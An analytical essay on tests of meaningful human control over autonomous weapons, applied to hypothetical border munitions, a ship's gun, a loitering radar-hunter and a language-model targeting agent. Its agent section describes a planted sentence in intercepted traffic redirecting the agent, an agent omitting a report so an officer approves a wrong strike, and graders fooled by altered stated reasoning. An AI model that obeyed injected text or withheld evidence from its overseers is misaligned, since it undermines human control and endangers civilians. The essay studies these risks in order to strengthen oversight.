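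Control has to serve all three purposes, so a government cannot offer good records in place of a fail-safe. This prevents some of the trade-offs that worry critics. An assessor could ask who would have noticed a malfunction in time, whom a prosecutor could charge, and who decided that these people should die. For the containers, nobody would have noticed a malfunction in time, and the answers to the other two questions are doubtful at best.

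To make the functions practical, Amoroso and Tamburrini use five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
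5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

By default, every weapon would need level 1 or 2. States could allow a lower level of control only by international agreement, in rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this level is enough". The conditions cover the weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works. Its purpose includes whether it attacks or defends, whether planners already know the target, and whether people are in the target. Where it operates matters because civilians or hostile machines may be present. Weapons that learn, swarm or loiter are less predictable, which counts in favour of levels 1 and 2.

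A rule that allows level 4 could cover defensive guns such as Phalanx. The munition on the road loiters and looks for targets that nobody has identified, so it would get no exception, and somebody would have to choose each carrier.

In this model, level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless operators confine the weapon so strictly in space and time that its targeting decisions are entirely and reliably traceable to them. One example is missiles fired together at a line of tanks that an operator has already identified. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini class this attack as level 1 because the operator decided to destroy those tanks, even though each missile seems to choose its own target.

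Amoroso and Tamburrini judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a box on the map for targets. The missile cannot loiter, so its user must be convinced that there are targets in the box, but the missile still picks them. They call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. They add that the Royal Air Force asked for a change in 2007, because a version that worked only in this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The manufacturer then added laser guidance so that a person could select the target. In this case, the rules of engagement, a form of institutional control, increased control at the engagement stage rather than replacing it.

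The Brimstone missile has two modes, so inspecting the hardware does not reveal the level of human control in a particular attack. An assessor also needs to know which mode the crew used and what the person involved did.

A government could cheat by overstating its level of human control. If an officer watches a screen and has two seconds to abort, the weapon is formally at level 4. If the officer approves every request without looking, it is formally at level 3. The levels describe who acts but don't measure how well they do it. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this and also want weapons to present information that people can understand and to explain proposed attacks in terms the operator can follow. They admit that many systems based on machine learning cannot yet do so, and they consider such weapons incompatible with proper control.

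The strict default is probably the model's best feature as a test. A state that wants less control has to justify it, and a weapon the drafters didn't foresee automatically needs a person to choose its targets. But a default binds only the states that accept it, and the governments that resisted a fixed standard in the CCW talks are unlikely to accept one that needs other states' agreement for every exception.

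### A checklist for each attack

After a particular attack, an investigator could use Roff and Moyes's elements of control as a checklist, though Roff and Moyes did not present them as one.

| Element | Evidence | How a state could meet it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Tests in the conditions of use, safe behaviour after faults, and a way for users to query the system | Test only in easy conditions, or build an interface that suits an expert in a laboratory |
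| Accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings | What the user received, and when | Issue a thick briefing file that is out of date or leaves out a known weakness |
| Timely human action and the possibility of timely intervention | The time of the order, and trials of the abort procedure | Install an automatic cut-out and call it intervention |
| Accountability to a certain standard | Named people, and what happened to those at fault in earlier cases | Name an officer who could not have known of the danger |

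An investigator with the commander's messages could fairly easily check what information the commander had. Engineers would need to assess the weapon's reliability. Accountability is best judged over years, by whether anyone faced consequences.

Because Roff and Moyes place the duty at the tactical level, the army cannot count the standing order as the human decision behind each launch. Nor can it count a person switching the containers on in spring. Roff and Moyes require a person to act while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and by autumn it would not be.

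Other parts of the checklist are loose. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do. Roff and Moyes say it may be difficult to specify in detail how much of each element is enough, and they expect governments to draw the line for political reasons. Two honest investigators could therefore apply the checklist to the same attack and disagree.

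One of their requirements is easier to apply. If nobody intervenes when someone should have, it must be possible to identify who could have. An army that cannot do this fails the test, however it defines "timely".

### Military lifecycle frameworks

Military researchers have tried to define human control in terms that a procurement office can specify. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes four years of work by a NATO research group. Both work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, though their paper is not British policy. They are well aware of the risk that human control will exist in name only.

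An earlier NATO team identified six dimensions of control. The user needs freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. The later group spread the work of securing these over a system's life, from law and policy through design, testing, training and mission planning to the mission and debriefing.

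The group also drafted requirements that engineers could design to and testers could use to reject a weapon. For instance, a system must give a trained person enough time to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The evidence would often come from live or simulated trials with trained users. These requirements are more concrete than anything in the other tests, and an army's acceptance testers could apply them now.

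But the group left each project to define "sufficient" with a measurable figure. One project might choose ten seconds and another half a second, and both weapons could pass. If the people who set the figure also want the weapon in service, the test may reflect little more than that wish. An outside body could help by setting the figures, or at least publishing them.

Boardman and McNeish also count limits set in advance as a way to affect the system's behaviour. Where nobody can supervise a system in real time, they say, control in advance may be the only feasible kind, and people must then think through the moral and legal contingencies beforehand. One draft requirement is therefore that the user have a sufficiently accurate understanding of the situation in which the system is likely to act without supervision. A strict assessor would fail the containers on this requirement, because nobody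 at headquarters can know what a border road will look like in six months, but a lenient one could accept a traffic survey as sufficient.

Activity alone can also satisfy a lifecycle framework. Boardman and McNeish describe one by Verdiesen and colleagues that divides oversight into three layers (governance, people working with technology, and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). The framework is useful for identifying where people can exercise control, but the army could put something in all nine boxes without proving that they did. Even the examples for the period during deployment include standard operating procedures, legal advice to commanders and monitoring for unexpected behaviour, none of which requires anyone to know about a particular attack.

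Boardman and McNeish also cite the philosopher Umbrello, who argues that control through design is more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does. His argument supports testing the design thoroughly, but not leaving the operator out. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control when several work together. Certifying one munition would therefore be little evidence that people can control a hundred that share data.

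### Why a total score can mislead

It is tempting to combine such elements into one number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, do this for state cyber operations. They give each system between 0 and 1 for how well the state understands it (*U*), can predict its targets (*P*), can override it (*O*), has time to intervene (*T*) and can audit it afterwards (*A*). The total is

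0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*.

The pass mark rises with the danger to civilians. If *π* is the chance that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian, and the military advantage must be at least fifteen times the harm, the pass mark is

0.7*π* + 0.3(1 − 1/15).

For *π* = 0.85 this comes to 0.875. Nayak and colleagues stress that the weights and the factor of fifteen are illustrative and that no court has adopted them.

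The scoring also lets good performance elsewhere make up for a weak ability to stop the system, which is a form of substitution. A system with full marks for everything except override, where it scores only 0.6, gets a total of 0.88 and passes, even though the pass mark assumes an override score of about 0.93.

If the containers get full marks for understanding, prediction and audit, and zero for override and time, their total is 0.60, which is enough to pass whenever *π* is below about 0.46. A weapon that nobody can stop would then pass, as long as even its most doubtful target was slightly more likely to be military than civilian. Nayak and colleagues therefore require assessors to check every component separately as well as the total. The same precaution makes sense for any of these tests, even those without numbers, because officials who weigh strengths against weaknesses informally can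 make the same mistake without noticing.

### Whether anyone could have changed or stopped the attack

A more direct test would be whether an identified person could have changed or stopped a particular attack, given the information and time they had. This test is an inference from several works discussed here, none of which proposes it in exactly this form. The NATO group's working description of control is that people can make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. Roff and Moyes want the people who could have intervened to be identifiable. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that human choices must actually shape the outcome, and that designs preventing a person's correction from taking effect undermine control. In a related definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls an outcome if some order would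 reliably bring it about and it would not happen without that order.

Without the requirement about information, almost any attack would pass the test, because somebody could always have refused to launch or buy the weapon. The attack in the hay truck case fails because the people with the power to prevent it were not the people with the information.

The army's arrangement could have passed if the army had given one officer both the full test results and a veto. The test requires that somebody, at some stage, had both the relevant facts and the power to act on them, but that person need not have been at the trigger. This matters for the dispute over distributed control, because the officer would have acted before the launch and might never have seen the truck.

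Several people can also pass the test together. If two officers must both agree to a strike, either can stop it. If one approval is enough, neither officer could have stopped the strike by refusing alone, because the other would have approved it. An assessor should then ask whether the two could have stopped it by sharing what they knew, and whether the army had given them a way to do so. Contributions that nobody brings together would not count as shared control.

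The test can be too strict. Nobody can stop an artillery shell in flight, but, as Wood would point out, it would be odd to conclude that the crew had no control over the gun. One failure of this kind proves little, but if a weapon regularly strikes long after the last chance to respond to new facts, its users control it less than an artillery crew controls a gun.

Assessors can therefore learn more by running the test many times before anyone uses the weapon. They might simulate a hundred missions in which a bus pulls up beside the carrier and count how often somebody changes or stops the strike. They would also need to simulate missions without a bus to see how often people abort needlessly. Like the share of errors that officers catch, the results would measure what people achieve rather than the duties they are assigned.

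For a real attack, investigators would need to know what each person could see and when, whether the link was working, who was on duty, what they were allowed to do, and how long they had. Military investigators could collect all this, and a court might be able to. An army could cheat most easily by waiting until something goes wrong and then picking a person who could in theory have acted. It should therefore have to name the people in advance and state what information each will receive.

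### How the tests treat the containers

| Test | Would the containers pass? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Probably not | Nobody can bring a munition back once it leaves its proper domain, but the army could argue about degree |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's model | No | The system is at level 5, without strict limits in space and time |
| Roff and Moyes's elements | No | No person starts each attack on current information |
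| NATO group's dimensions | Possibly | Limits set in advance count, and each project fills in its own thresholds |
| Total score of Nayak and colleagues | Sometimes | The total of 0.60 is enough when the targets are unlikely to be civilian |
| The same scores, checked one by one | No | The override score is zero |
| Counterfactual test | No | Nobody knew about the particular attack and had the power to affect it |

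The containers pass when assessors may offset weaknesses with strengths, or when the army may choose its own thresholds. Lifecycle thinking is not the cause, since Roff and Moyes's test covers the whole of a weapon's life and the containers still fail it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels partly assume what critics of distributed control need to prove, because they rank weapons by how much a person does during the attack. The counterfactual test does this less, because a well-informed planner could pass it. If the standing order had covered one hour on a closed road that headquarters could see, and an officer there could have shut the containers down before a launch, the answer might have been different.

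### Secrecy, logs and outside audit

All of these tests depend on facts that armies keep secret. Roff and Moyes noted in 2016 that much of what is known about autonomous weapons is either classified or speculative. Someone who films a munition hitting a truck cannot tell whether an officer approved the strike, only watched it or paid no attention. A software update could also remove the need for approval without visibly changing the weapon.

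Logs are the obvious way to check whether control was real. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Gubrud and Altmann's proposal that states should record every engagement and make the records available to a treaty organisation on request. The organisation could request them only when it had sufficient evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. This condition protects military secrets, but the best evidence of such an attack would often be in the records. Inspectors would mostly see cases where something had gone visibly wrong, and would miss attacks that nobody controlled but that happened to hit the right target.

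Random checks would deal with this better. If 5% of a large number of attacks took place without real control, an auditor who examined 59 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. If the share were 1%, the auditor would need to examine about 300 for the same chance. These figures assume that the auditor always recognises when control was missing, and that the army hands over a complete list of attacks and lets the auditor draw the sample.

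The content of the logs matters more than their number. An officer who pressed "approve" at 14:03 may have judged the request carefully or not at all, and the record would be the same. To apply the counterfactual test, an auditor would also need the picture on the screen, the time the request arrived, the number of other requests waiting, the state of the link, and the requests the officer refused. The containers' logs would be full of sensor data but would include no human decision about a particular attack, because there would be none to record.

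An army might also alter its logs. It could make this harder without revealing any secrets by giving an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each log on the day of the attack. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. An inquiry that obtained the log years later could therefore tell whether the army had edited it. The method cannot show that the original log was truthful, or that the army submitted a fingerprint for every attack.

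It is also hard to decide how independent the auditor should be. Nayak and colleagues give full marks for audit if a body outside the unit that used the system can review the system's logs, so another office in the same army would qualify. That office can see classified material and may well be honest, but it answers to the same leaders as the unit. A parliamentary committee or an independent inspector would be further removed, and an ally further still, though the ally might have its own reasons to keep quiet. A treaty organisation would be the most independent but the least likely to gain access, because the states that had "traceability" taken out of the expert group's final report would be unlikely to welcome its inspectors.

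Nayak and colleagues suggest ways to discourage secrecy. They give the lowest mark to any aspect of a system that public reports don't cover, so a state gains nothing by withholding information. This may be unfair to an army that controls its weapons well but says nothing about them, though the army can correct the mark by disclosing more. Their draft treaty text would make a state responsible for harm that an autonomous cyber system causes within its authorisation, unless the state can show both that the system scored above the pass mark and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to produce the records it holds.

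They would also have an independent AI governance expert and an IHL specialist sit on each legal review, and have states deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of a system becoming operational. They know of no state that has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon, so even this would be a large change. Outsiders would then know that a review exists and, if allowed to read it, what conditions it set, but not whether commanders kept to them.

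Inspectors could learn something from a staged exercise without reading source code or combat logs. They could give the weapon's operators a simulated mission, add a bus at a moment they choose and see what happens. This would avoid Turkey's concern about sharing source code and training data. But the army could still prepare its best crew and give them one request at a time instead of twenty. The result would be more realistic if inspectors could pick the crew from the duty roster and base the workload on the army's wartime plans, though those plans are probably what the army would least like to show them.

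## The tests applied to three kinds of system

The border containers are an imaginary case, meant to expose weak tests. Systems that armed forces already use or are developing are harder to judge. The three here are a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, a munition that spends hours searching for radars, and a language-model agent that gathers intelligence, ranks targets and passes tasks to other systems. The gun and the munition are real kinds of weapon, but the missions and numbers below are hypothetical. The agent combines functions that the Pentagon and its contractors have announced.

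| Test | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Passes in open water | Fails | Fails unless separate software enforces its limits |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels | Passes as an exception, at level 4 | Fails | Passes on paper, at level 2 |
| Roff and Moyes's elements | Mostly passes | Fails | Fails |
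| NATO group's dimensions | Probably passes | Might pass | Probably fails |
| Total score of Nayak and colleagues | Depends on the place | Sometimes passes | Sometimes passes |
| Counterfactual test | Passes if whoever switches it on knows what is flying nearby | Passes only for facts known before launch | Passes only if the officer can learn what the agent left out |

### A gun that defends a ship

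Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, describes two such guns, Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which engineers developed in the 1970s without artificial intelligence. Someone has to switch the gun on. It then searches for, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits the operators have set. People supervise it while it runs and could physically disable it if it stopped responding to commands.

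The gun does well on most tests when it is used out at sea. Its operating domain is defined by a few quantities that it can measure, and testers can check on a firing range that it ignores anything outside that domain. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for supervised defensive guns would probably cover it.

The supervisor contributes less than this suggests. Suppose the ship's radar picks up a missile six kilometres away and the gun opens fire at two. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers those four kilometres in about 13 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes about 4. The supervisor has time to press a switch but hardly any to find out anything new. On the counterfactual test, control of the gun therefore rests mainly with whoever decides to switch it on, who may have had hours to learn what is flying nearby.

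This matters because, as Schraagen notes, such guns also destroy friendly targets that match their criteria. Suppose one of the fleet's own jets flies fast and straight towards the ship with a broken radio. The air controllers are expecting it, but the gun's supervisor does not know about it. As in the hay truck case, the people who have the information cannot prevent the strike. A change in doctrine could correct this by requiring controllers to report every returning aircraft to the supervisor, who would hold the gun's fire until the aircraft had landed. The ship would be more exposed during those minutes.

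The tests begin to give different results when the ship moves. If the gun gets full marks for understanding, prediction and audit, 0.8 for override and 0.2 for time, Nayak and colleagues' formula gives it a total of 0.86. In mid-ocean, where even the most doubtful match might have only a 5% chance of being civilian, the pass mark is about 0.32. In a strait under a busy air route, where that chance might be 90%, the pass mark is 0.91 and the same gun fails. It might still meet the NATO group's requirements there if the project had set its thresholds for the open ocean. An assessor who required a high mark for time, whatever the total, would wrongly reject the gun even in mid-ocean, where hardly anyone objects to it.

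Schraagen also considers two possible upgrades. Software that could distinguish friend from foe might make the gun more intelligent, but not much more autonomous. A gun that switched itself on would be more autonomous, less predictable and less trusted. Human control of the gun depends mainly on the decision to switch it on, so removing that decision would put the ship in much the same position as the army with the containers.

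### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition such as the Harpy to spend six hours searching 2,000 square kilometres for one type of air-defence radar, with no link to its operator.

The munition's target profile may be as narrow as the gun's. A military radar reveals its position by transmitting, and it can't surrender. But the mission is clearly unacceptable under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model. The munition is at level 5, and searching 2,000 square kilometres for six hours is far from the strict confinement they require for an exception. The mission also fails on Roff and Moyes's elements. Nobody can intervene, and if the latest reconnaissance was an hour old at launch, a strike at the end of the search relies on seven-hour-old information.

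The counterfactual test gives a mixed result. If an airport in the search area has long used a radar that resembles the military one, a planner could have found this out and moved the search. But if a ceasefire begins in the fourth hour, the commander knows that the munition should not attack anything and cannot stop it. The commander also cannot save a radar that friendly troops have just captured. In both cases the commander lacks the power to act on the information, whereas the supervisor of the ship's gun lacked the information itself.

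Schraagen would disagree with this verdict. He argues that people program the target parameters of loitering munitions just as they do for guided missiles, and he considers the distinction between a specific target and a class of targets superficial. He compares looking only at what happens after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the whole hospital is organised.

The comparison with the nurse is a good reason to investigate designers and planners. If ceasefire talks were already under way, investigators could fairly blame them for launching a weapon that nobody could recall. But being to blame would not have enabled them to stop the strike. Schraagen himself accepts that general areas and general classes of target increase the risk of false matches and of harm to bystanders.

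The munition could still pass the NATO group's test, because the group counts limits set in advance as control when nobody can supervise a system in real time. Much depends on why nobody can, since an army that left out the link to save money could not fairly cite its absence as a reason to accept less control.

Adding a communications link would do most to change the verdict, provided the munition disabled itself when jamming cut the connection. If it kept searching, an enemy could jam the link and the munition would again fail the tests. A change in doctrine could have a similar effect without a link. Commanders could wait until reconnaissance had located particular radars, then send the munition to those sites for twenty minutes. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, a person would then have selected the targets.

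Shorter missions have a military disadvantage. Radar crews can switch off their radars and wait out a short mission, so an army may want a munition to circle for hours to deter them from switching back on. A longer search is easier to justify over open sea, where only warships carry matching radars, because fewer relevant facts can change, although a ceasefire is just as likely there as elsewhere.

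It is unclear how often armies use such weapons without supervision. Schraagen mentions a disputed case in Libya in 2020 and a *New Scientist* report that Ukraine was using drones that could identify and attack military objects on their own.

### An agent built on a language model

An agent in this sense is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) explains how one works. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and breaks it into steps. It carries out a step with tools such as databases, searches or program code, examines the result, plans the next step, and repeats this until it assesses that the goal has been achieved. A memory stores earlier steps and observations. Engineers call the part that manages this cycle the orchestration layer.

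The Pentagon launched a project of this kind, Agent Network, in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", but do not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon's website ai.mil describes a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists predictive targeting among the first uses.

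Other military uses are less directly connected to strikes. During the war with Iran, the US command that moves troops and cargo used software that manages agents within the Maven system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which draws on an interview in DefenseScoop. The Marine Corps is testing agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions when cut off from higher command, according to Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), which summarises a study by the US Government Accountability Office. None of these accounts describes an agent ordering a strike.

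In the hypothetical case, a commander asks an agent to find the radars that threaten tomorrow's flights, propose strikes and stay clear of civilians. The agent searches intercepted signals, satellite images and old reports, and sends a drone to look at three sites. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, describe a similar step in a plan by the contractor Scale AI, in which an agent immediately tasks a better sensor when a crude one gives an unusual reading. The commander's agent then ranks nine sites and passes the top four to software that plans the munitions' routes. An officer approves or refuses each strike.

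### Why instructions and tests constrain an agent less

Software applies a target profile by comparing measurements with stored limits. If a radar's frequency and pulse pattern fall within those limits, the munition attacks, and the same readings give the same result each time. An instruction such as "Stay clear of civilians" contains no such limits, so a language model has to infer from the context how far away is clear and who counts as a civilian, and its answer may vary from one site to the next. A more explicit rule may not solve the problem, because, as Davidovic points out, even if the program states when the agent must consult a human, a language model may still have to interpret what that rule requires.

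Testing is also harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, to find the assumptions behind them. Testers can't try every situation, so they sort situations into classes and try an example from each. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit that would only move from one support area to another. The other protects the main attack and would leave an hour before it starts. A tester could put both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and try only the harmless one.

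An agent may also act differently when given the same instruction twice, because each step affects the next. If every step had a 99% chance of being acceptable and the steps were independent, a sequence of 20 steps would be error-free 82% of the time, and a sequence of 50 only about 60%. Real steps are not independent. An early misreading may spoil everything after it, or a later step may correct it, so testers have to examine whole sequences.

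Test results for agents also go out of date sooner. If a munition's sensor made no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was no more than about one in a thousand under those conditions. They could rely on this until somebody modified the munition or the conditions changed. An agent with a memory may behave differently a week later even if nobody has changed its software, because it has stored new material. Its operators may also connect it to new databases and tools. They could freeze its memory as it was when tested, but would lose much of the benefit.

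An enemy can exploit the agent's use of language too. Models do not reliably separate what they read from what they have been told to do, so the agent might treat a sentence planted in an intercepted message as an order. A false radar signal can make a munition hit the wrong object but can't give it a new goal.

Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from how agents work and did no experiments. They also could not see classified programmes, which may have solved some of them. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) makes the stronger claim that each of the main abilities of military agents introduces a way of losing control that has no equivalent in traditional automation. Developers themselves have had trouble with testing. Richard and colleagues cite failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluation programmes, which the companies disclosed in July 2026.

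### When approval comes too late

The officer can refuse all four strikes, but by then the agent has chosen which sources to search, which five sites to drop and which reports to mention. If an old report identified one of the four radars as a civilian weather station and the agent left that report out, the officer has no reason to refuse that strike. Davidovic compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer withheld evidence of an alibi. The prosecutor filed the charge, but anyone asking why it happened would look at what the police officer withheld.

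Inspectors could measure the problem by planting such a report in 100 simulated missions. If the agent passes it on in 60 of them and the officer then refuses the strike 90% of the time, the officer prevents 54 of the 100 mistaken strikes. A perfectly attentive officer would prevent 60, and more training could not raise that number unless the officer had another source of information.

Approval can also come too early. The officer might approve a strike on condition that the drone confirms the site. If cloud then hides the site and the agent accepts an intercepted signal as confirmation instead, the strike that goes ahead is not quite the one the officer approved.

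The speed of these systems leaves little time to notice such changes. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026).

### How the agent does on the tests

Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels rule out the radar-hunting munition, but the agent satisfies them easily. The officer makes the final choice, which puts the system at level 2, even though the agent has already done most of the work. Amoroso and Tamburrini also require understandable explanations, and that requirement might still rule the agent out.

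Roff and Moyes's elements give a clearer result, because a person acts in time but without accurate information and using unpredictable technology. The agent also fails the counterfactual test if the officer had no way to learn about the missing report. Davidovic proposes a similar standard, under which human judgement must help explain the outcome, not merely be one of its causes.

The total score is less helpful because systems with different problems can get similar totals. If the agent gets 0.3 each for understanding and prediction, 1 for override, 0.5 for time and 0.8 for audit, its total is 0.58, close to the 0.60 that the containers could reach. Yet the army can't stop the containers, even though it understands them, and its problem with the agent is knowing when to use its ability to stop a strike.

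Better design could improve these results. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. It could stop the agent from sending anything to a weapon without an officer's authorisation, or from proposing sites outside a certain area. Engineers could then enforce an operating domain for the agent. Writing such a rule against excessive harm to civilians would be much harder.

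Doctrine could set an expiry date for test results and make a named person responsible for renewing them. This may be difficult when there are many AI agents. A defence intelligence official told Defense One that various Pentagon offices were starting to use agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

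Auditors should compare the agent's actions with the original evidence, because reading the agent's own account of its reasons would not be an adequate check. Richard and colleagues cite research on language models that grade agents' work, which found that changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

The most useful change at the engagement stage would be to have an analyst search the original reports on each proposed site without the agent's help. The officer could then learn about the weather station and refuse the strike, and the arrangement could pass the counterfactual test. But the search might take hours, whereas the Pentagon promises options within seconds. If the army instead removed the officer and let the agent send targets straight to the munitions, the agent and munitions together would be an autonomous weapon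 system at level 5.

### What agents change in the dispute

Defenders of distributed control rely heavily on the human work done before a strike. Ekelhof's pilot could bomb a compound without seeing it because analysts had studied it and other people had checked their conclusions. If an agent does that analysis, people no longer carry out the stage where, on this account, they had the most control. An army could still point to human involvement in design, testing, legal review, planning and approval, even if nobody at those stages had examined the evidence about the particular target.

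This system is also a problem for critics, who usually ask for a human decision closer to the attack. It includes one, but that decision achieves little because the officer depends on what the agent has selected. A rule that required only human approval would accept this system and forbid the radar-hunting munition, even though planners may understand the munition much better.

Commanders have always depended on human analysts, who also leave things out, but a commander can question an analyst, who has read the reports and can answer for what was omitted. Davidovic argues that agents that combine battlefield data or manage battles in lethal operations are incompatible with context-appropriate human judgement and control. This seems right for an agent that decides what an officer will see, but too broad for one that only finds documents for analysts to read.

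Davidovic rejects a ban on agents for these purposes as unrealistic. She recommends relying less on human judgement where it can't be effective, and more on better testing and on controls that no language model interprets. Critics who accept her diagnosis could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion, that armies should be required to keep people in the analysis even if that means finding fewer targets.
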